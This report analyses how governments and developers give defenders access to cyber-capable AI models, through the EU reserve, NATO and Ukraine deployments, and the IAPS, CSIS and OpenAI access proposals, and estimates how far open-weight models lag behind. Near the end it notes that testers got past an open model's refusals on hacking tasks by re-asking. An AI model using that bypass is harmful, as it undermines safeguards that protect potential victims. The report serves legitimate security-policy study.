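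The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private incident-response companies that the EU has vetted and hired in advance. It comes from the Cyber Solidarity Act, a 2025 law that the European Commission (2026) describes as adding practical support for member states to the EU's existing rules. National crisis authorities and response teams can call on the reserve, and so can CERT-EU on behalf of EU institutions. Countries outside the EU can too, if their agreement with the EU's Digital Europe funding programme allows it. A hospital has to apply through its national authorities. The incident must also be serious, so an ordinary ransomware attack on one small company wouldn't normally qualify.

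The EU funds the reserve through Digital Europe, and ENISA runs it. In August 2025 the Commission entrusted ENISA with €36 million for three years, or €12 million a year. If one responder cost €2,000 a day, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would buy 6,000 working days a year, or about 220 for each of the 27 member states. This could greatly help one badly damaged hospital network, but the reserve would run out very quickly if a flaw like those in PHP let attackers into hundreds of organisations in the same week.

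Countries that need no emergency help can still benefit, because the act lets the EU convert unused days into preparation, such as testing an organisation's defences. Preparation may be the better use of the money for anyone with old equipment. There is little public information on how often governments have called on the reserve, so it is hard to tell whether €12 million a year is too little or whether part of it goes unused.

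### NATO's 300 billion tokens

NATO gets OpenAI's cyber models through its Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. The agency uses them to find bugs, investigate suspicious activity and deploy fixes. OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output.

That sounds enormous, and it is a lot of computing. But agents often read the same text again and again, because each step may send the model everything it has seen so far. Suppose an agent starts with c tokens of code and adds k tokens of notes and results at each of n steps. Then

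tokens read = n × c + k × n × (n − 1) / 2

In an invented example, an agent starts with 50,000 tokens of code and adds 1,000 at each of 100 steps. Because it rereads everything at each step, it reads nearly 10 million tokens to examine the original 50,000. 300 billion tokens would cover about 30,000 such jobs a month, or 1,000 a day. OpenAI calls its figure "raw", which probably means it includes this repetition. "Up to" also suggests a peak month, so the usual amount may be lower.

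The count shows that NATO's staff went well beyond a small trial, but not whether NATO's networks have become harder to break into. It would be just as high if half of those jobs had made no progress. A badly designed agent uses more tokens than a good one to find the same flaw, and a careless search of unimportant code can use more than either.

Even a count of confirmed flaws would be a weaker measure of NATO's security than it seems. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Some of the rest may have gone unexploited because defenders fixed them in time, but attackers would probably have ignored most of them anyway. NATO would learn more by measuring how long serious flaws stay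 unfixed on its systems in use. It has good reasons not to publish that figure, but it could share it with member governments.

#### Agents in an exercise

OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia organised in November. In a new part of the training, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, using Daybreak in the exercise's technical environment. OpenAI says that human operators worked alongside the agents and that the training emphasised human oversight. Tucker (2026) also reported on the exercise in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

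"Cyber operations" can include attacks as well as defence. An exercise is a sensible place to test how an agent behaves when it meets something its orders don't cover, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to do so. OpenAI's account doesn't give the results, such as how often a person had to stop an agent.

#### Ukraine's civilian infrastructure

Ukraine's essential services face constant cyberattacks, and its Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure. The aim is to find software flaws, then write and test fixes faster. OpenAI has therefore gone beyond its September pledge of subsidised tools, but it hasn't said how many flaws Ukrainian teams have found or fixed.

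Ukraine would probably benefit more from fast repairs than any other country discussed here, but a mistake would probably also do it more harm. Russia would value a list of flaws in a power company's control systems, and OpenAI may see part of that list through its monitoring. The ministry can limit the danger by giving the model code without the names and locations of the sites that run it. Engineers also have to choose when to restart a control system, which is harder when the grid is already short of power.

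### The choices for countries without a leading developer

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, published by the British think tank Chatham House on 3 June 2026, before the US restriction, compares two choices for "middle powers", countries with some influence but no leading AI developer. Under alignment, a country offers an American or Chinese company something the company wants, such as public data, energy or preferential treatment, in return for access. Under coordination, countries share information and negotiate together.

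The United Arab Emirates, an example of alignment outside Europe, was offered nationwide access to a chatbot under OpenAI's programme for partner countries. A public chatbot is very different from a model that writes exploits for a national response team. Chatham House finds only a weak link between building AI infrastructure for a foreign company and better cyber defence, and warns that alignment doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis.

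Events soon supported the warning. In September, even Britain, one of America's closest allies, temporarily lost early access to the newest models. Its friendly relationship with the United States helped restore access, so political alignment has some value, but a hospital cannot rely on it when planning its security.

#### Negotiating together

Chatham House prefers that countries coordinate through an existing loose network on AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. It wants the network to share information about threats and support response teams that can work across borders. Countries acting as a bloc would also have bargaining power, because AI companies want to keep customers' trust and avoid a disruption that spreads through the whole economy. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for use in a crisis.

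Pooling demand could also reduce wasted work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools reported the same flaws. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from around nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. National agencies could avoid adding to this load by dividing the projects among themselves and sending one checked report for each flaw. The same concern about maintainers came up in ENISA's consultations (ENISA, 2026).

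Chatham House partly acknowledges the limits of coordination. Its network was not designed for political action and nominally includes the United States, so members couldn't easily use it to bargain with Washington. Chatham House also doubts that the next big advance will come from outside America or China. The EU offers mixed evidence that coordination works. The bloc of 27 countries got access to Mythos 5, but only after months and without the version that selected US organisations already had. Even a company that wants to sell to the whole EU can't hand over a model if its own government forbids it.

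#### Building or downloading a model

A country that builds its own model can't lose it to a foreign export rule. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cyber agency ANSSI, told Clubic in June that France's certification scheme for cloud services guards against some risks, such as a foreign "kill switch", but can't guarantee access to technology whose export a government has blocked. He wants national or European alternatives without attempting complete self-sufficiency. This seems right as a long-term aim, but it offers little to a response team that has to search a router's code next week. A European model a year behind the leading ones would also mostly find flaws that attackers already knew about.

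Open-weight models are available now, and a Russian security-monitoring centre, RED Security SOC, uses two Chinese ones, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on servers run by a domestic supplier. The centre's lead analyst says in Xakep's *Ведущий аналитик RED Security SOC о применении ИИ в мониторинге безопасности* (2026) that it keeps sensitive investigations away from outside models but uses cloud services for work such as market research. He adds that new models appear so fast that it is practically impossible to install them all.

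These models can be cheap as well as private. In April the security company Forescout tested 50 models and ranked the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as the two most capable. DeepSeek 3.2, another Chinese model, handled basic tasks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that running all the tests with it cost less than $0.70. Forescout didn't compare these models with Mythos. The hardware to run a large model privately would also add much more to the cost.

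No one abroad can switch off an open model that an agency has already downloaded, but the agency may not get later versions. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre after new US rules on remote access, according to a report relayed by ASPI. A government that relies on Chinese open models therefore depends partly on US policy and on Chinese companies' willingness to keep releasing them.

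Most countries would do well to use American models when they can get them and to keep an open-weight model installed and tested. CERT Polska, for example, could run its next router search with both kinds of model and record which flaws only the American one found. It would then know roughly what it would lose if its access to the American model ended.

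## Proposals for wider government-backed access

So far, defenders' access to the strongest models has depended on a company's decision, sometimes on the US government's approval, and nearly always on having staff who can apply. Three published proposals would change this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research group, wants developers to match each model to the defenders who can use it safely, and the federal government to negotiate access for defenders the companies have overlooked. CSIS would combine access with much more work on repairs. OpenAI wants to widen its own programme.

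OpenAI would sell more of its product if governments adopted its plan. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the CSIS strategy. Google develops frontier models and took part in Glasswing. IAPS has no model to sell, but its researchers coined the term "differential access" and would naturally like to see the idea adopted.

### Matching models to defenders

IAPS published its framework for differential access in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), almost a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Differential access means shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain more than attackers. Under the framework, developers can grant three types of access, which they can combine.

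| Type of access | Suited to | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk models, including those no stronger than open ones | Opens access widely and encourages defenders with discounts, early access or training |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk models | Checks identities, gives some users more abilities than others and monitors use |
| Deny by Default | Models that could give a criminal group the abilities of a state | Admits a few defenders after strict checks and monitors them continuously |

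To choose among them, a developer tests the model, sets a goal, selects defenders, chooses a type of access, and then plans the support and technical controls. The tests grade the model from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skills of a well-funded state) in several areas, such as finding flaws or avoiding detection. The highest grade determines how cautious the developer should be, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. IAPS uses these grades as a stand-in for risk, because real risk also depends on factors that are harder to measure, such as how cheaply attackers could use the model.

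The goal should be specific, because one as broad as "fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates for access. A goal of searching existing open-source code narrows the list to security researchers and groups that run large scans. The developer then judges each candidate's maturity (its own security and its ability to use AI tools) and criticality (how much depends on it). IAPS gives priority to "keystone defenders" such as Microsoft or CISA, which score high on both, and to critical organisations with little capacity, such as many power companies. Skilled security researchers come next.

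The small water utility described earlier belongs in the top priority group of this ranking, but IAPS also strongly recommends limiting advanced access to organisations that already have reasonable security and a way to oversee AI use, and the utility has neither. Under the framework, a security company or a government could run the model on the utility's behalf, so the utility would get the results without needing its own account.

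IAPS also describes four example schemes. In one, a small coalition of keystone defenders search their own software for flaws. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) says this is much like what Anthropic later built. In the most restrictive scheme, a government keeps a very powerful model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences by imitating an attack by a hostile state. A city could learn how such an attacker would get in without using the model itself. That would help a city that had already fixed its obvious weaknesses, but most cities still have many.

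OpenAI objects to restricting models to "a very small number of approved partners". Its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, has five pillars: wider access to defensive tools, coordination between government and industry, protection of the models themselves, monitoring of their use, and help for ordinary people. People already use ChatGPT for the last of these, sending it over 15 million messages a month to ask whether something is a scam.

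The first pillar builds on Trusted Access for Cyber. Users would get more access the more OpenAI trusted them, the more they needed it and the more people they protected. The plan promises access for every level of government, including health systems, emergency management and the offices that pay benefits. OpenAI also intends to extend access to democratic allies over time. The middle type of access in the IAPS framework is also tiered, so OpenAI and IAPS disagree less about using tiers than about who should run them.

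### Who would run it, and with what money?

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, calls for the White House to take the lead. They argue that AI companies can't see classified intelligence about attackers, and that the companies' programmes seem to involve large technology firms more than federal agencies and infrastructure operators. The companies also concentrate on their strongest models, which are too expensive for constant use. Mythos, for example, costs an estimated 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to the memo. It proposes three federal initiatives.

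| Initiative | Who would lead | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| A federal access strategy | The national cyber director, the National Security Council and the White House budget office | Identify which agencies, contractors and operators need access most, and negotiate it with developers |
| Safer government software | The budget office, CISA and the standards agency NIST | Find and fix flaws in software that the government itself maintains, and update the rules for writing it |
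| Automated defence | CISA, the NSA, NIST and national laboratories | Test federal networks with AI agents, write standards, and find other protections for machines that operators can't patch |

The agreements with developers would cover future models as well as current ones. Such an agreement could have spared CISA its nine-week wait for Mythos Preview, though it would not have protected anyone from the export restriction on Mythos 5. The work on government software is also needed because, while Microsoft will fix Windows whether or not an agency asks, nobody outside the government is responsible for programs that the government maintains for its own use.

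The memo is much weaker on funding. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to invest in these tools, but they specify neither an amount nor a source of funds. Their plan also relies heavily on CISA, which is already short of staff. An earlier memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, recommended grants, training and technical help for state and local governments, and an expansion of federal research competitions.

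CSIS is clearer about who should pay. It wants Congress to fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and to require, or at least strongly encourage, organisations to look for flaws and patch them. The executive branch would rank the flaws and share patches that work for many users. Technology companies would contribute tools and expertise, and a new or existing nonprofit could pool money for open-source maintainers.

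CSIS also wants the government to use its purchasing to improve software security. Agencies would write minimum security requirements with help from AI companies and software firms, and six months later these would apply to all software bought by the government or its contractors. This needs no new law and could also improve products that hospitals and cities buy. CSIS suggests asking Glasswing's members for help, and several of them sell software to the government. They may well know best what is feasible, but they also have a reason to prefer requirements that their own products already meet.

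CSIS argues that intelligence agencies should not keep for spying any flaws found while the government reviews an unreleased model, because a rival could find the same flaws within months. The rule would settle a question that Executive Order 14409 left open, but only for flaws found during the review, not for those the NSA finds with the same model a month later.

CSIS would also require the review for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and would make it as transparent as possible. The order made the review voluntary, and the White House has kept the details private. CSIS supports the order's 30-day limit and would require a strong justification for any longer delay.

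#### Reaching organisations that can't use a model

OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate these models themselves. It plans to reach them through security vendors, sector organisations, CISA-supported programmes and managed security providers (companies that look after other organisations' defences). One provider could use a single account to help hundreds of utilities.

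A break-in at that provider could also expose all of them. TechInformed points out that OpenAI's approach shifts more of the risk of poor oversight onto the intermediaries. It cites a report by the security company Guardz in which 26 percent of detections were for abuse of remote management tools, the programs such providers use to reach their customers' computers. Guardz sells security to these providers, so it has an interest in the problem. The water utility's contractor does, however, connect through these tools.

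Ee and Kraprayoon think that even a well-chosen intermediary needs tools built for the job. They want national laboratories to test AI defences on digital copies of control systems, so that a mistake doesn't stop a real pump. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals, with simulated hospitals for testing. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give vendors a reason to serve small customers. They could also pay for engineers to work alongside local staff. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks and pension funds, which would lose money in a large attack, help to pay, but don't explain how to get them to contribute.

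### The designs compared

| Question | IAPS | CSIS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets users? | The developer or an independent body; the government negotiates access for priority users | Existing company programmes | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Developers through discounts and grants; the government, with no budget named | Congress, companies and charities | No figure in April; up to $1 billion in credits since September |
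| Who comes first? | Keystone defenders and critical organisations with little capacity | For funding: open-source projects, small firms and local utilities | Organisations that protect many others, starting with finance |
| What must users report? | Varies with risk; the developer monitors use | Security breaches, through a system led by CISA | Abuse of the model |
| How does access end? | It can expire after a set time or when the job is done | Not specified | OpenAI can cut quotas, demand a new login, lower the tier or remove access |
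| What happens to flaws found? | Agreements should protect data on flaws in federal networks | Fix them quickly; keep none from the pre-release review for spying | No specific rule |

The IAPS framework's rules for ending access are better for users than those in OpenAI's plan, because users know in advance when their permission expires. OpenAI can react faster to a stolen account, which matters more in an emergency. A public programme could combine the two approaches by granting access for a fixed term, suspending it immediately if something looks wrong, and setting a deadline for telling the user why.

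IAPS also has the best proposal for handling conflicts of interest in vetting. An independent body could run the checks when a developer would otherwise have to judge a competitor. Developers have no obvious reason to give up that control, so a government would probably have to ask them to during negotiations.

Software companies also want more predictable access. In June, BSA (2026), a software trade group, called for a structured process that gives trusted defenders access to models before release. Its members would probably be among those defenders. The request can still be reasonable, because they can fix their own products, but BSA and a city will disagree about which organisations count as "trusted defenders".

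### Two places, four applicants

Suppose a government has negotiated early access for two organisations, and four apply: a cloud provider, a hospital network, the volunteers who maintain the image library, and the small city. The figures below are invented.

| Applicant | People protected | Paid security work, hours a week | Rank by people protected | Rank by lack of other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
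| Cloud provider | 50 million | 12,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Image library | 20 million | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital network | 2 million | 240 | 3 | 3 |
| City | 100,000 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If the government ranks the candidates by the number of people protected, the places go to the cloud provider and the library. If it ranks them by lack of other help, the places go to the city and the library. The hospital network misses out under both rankings. OpenAI's priorities are closer to the first ranking, while CSIS's funding priorities are closer to the second.

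Both rankings leave out how much difference a place would make. Let P be the number of people protected, q the chance that the applicant fixes a serious flaw in time without early access, and r the chance with it. Then

extra people protected, on average = P × (r − q)

The cloud provider might improve from 90 to 92 percent, because it would have found most flaws anyway. That would protect 1 million more people. The library's volunteers might go from 10 to 30 percent, which would protect 4 million more. The hospital network might go from 40 to 60 percent and protect 400,000 more. The city has nobody to act on the findings, so it might go from 10 to 15 percent and protect only 5,000 more.

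On this measure, the library and the cloud provider get the places. But it gives a patient whose operation is cancelled the same weight as a customer who can't open a photo album. Ee and Kraprayoon distinguish ranking defenders by their reach from ranking them by the consequences of an attack, including recovery time. If the government thinks a failure would harm each patient more than two and a half times as much as each cloud customer, the hospital network should get the second place. That judgement seems reasonable, but it can't be calculated from reach alone, so officials should publish the weights they use.

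The city ranks last under any plausible weighting, and it would gain more from an engineer who installs the library's patch than from its own account.

### How long the head start lasts

All three designs assume that a head start helps defenders. It does if attackers lack a similar model, fixes arrive in time, and access doesn't leak.

The best estimate of how long attackers have to wait for open-weight models to match closed ones is 4 to 7 months, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared them with older closed models. The estimate comes from GLM-5.2's results. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only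 as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind in the simulation.

AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A more important limit is that the comparison includes no closed models from after February. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes later tests of another Chinese open model, and the results fit the earlier estimate.

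Other estimates vary. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, while Ee and Kraprayoon cite a past lag of about eight months for open-weight models. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has models of this class or will have them in just under a year. A state may keep its best model secret, so public tests of open models can't show when its spies catch up, and defenders may have no head start against those spies.

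#### Fixes have to arrive in time

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect recent advances in AI to favour attackers in the near term, partly because checking alerts and coordinating a response across teams are hard to speed up.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let L be the lag in months before attackers have a similar model, w the months a defender waits for access, and h the months it takes to fix half of its serious flaws. If it keeps fixing half of what remains every h months, then

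share fixed before attackers catch up = 1 − 2^(−(L − w) / h)

The table uses AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for L. The repair times are invented.

| Time to fix half the flaws | Access at once | Access after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 37–55% | 21–44% |
| Two months | 75–91% | 50–82% |

A slow organisation that waits two months for access fixes between 21 and 44 percent of its flaws in time. Ending the wait raises this to between 37 and 55 percent, while keeping the wait but fixing flaws three times as fast raises it to between 50 and 82 percent. This supports CSIS's emphasis on repairs, although the calculation overstates all these shares because it assumes that the defender finds all its flaws on the first day and that no new ones appear.

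#### Leaks and open models

Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each of 200 organisations had a 0.5 percent chance of losing control of an account during the head start, the chance of at least one loss would be about 63 percent. With 2,000 organisations, at least one loss would be almost certain. A programme of that size can still work if somebody notices a stolen account quickly, because the developer can close it. But the developer can't recall stolen model weights, so Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal agreements to include government help with protecting them, and OpenAI's plan includes stricter controls on its own staff.

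Open-weight models lack even these controls. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either of the two Claude models.

Once an open model can do the same work, keeping a city or a small hospital away from the closed one no longer protects anybody. Under IAPS's framework, Promote Access is the suggested approach when open models already match a developer's own. A government could write its agreements so that restrictions on a model ease automatically when AISI or its American counterpart finds an open equivalent. Defenders can use the open models too. A hospital network that has used its head start to learn to test and install patches could cheaply rescan its systems every week.
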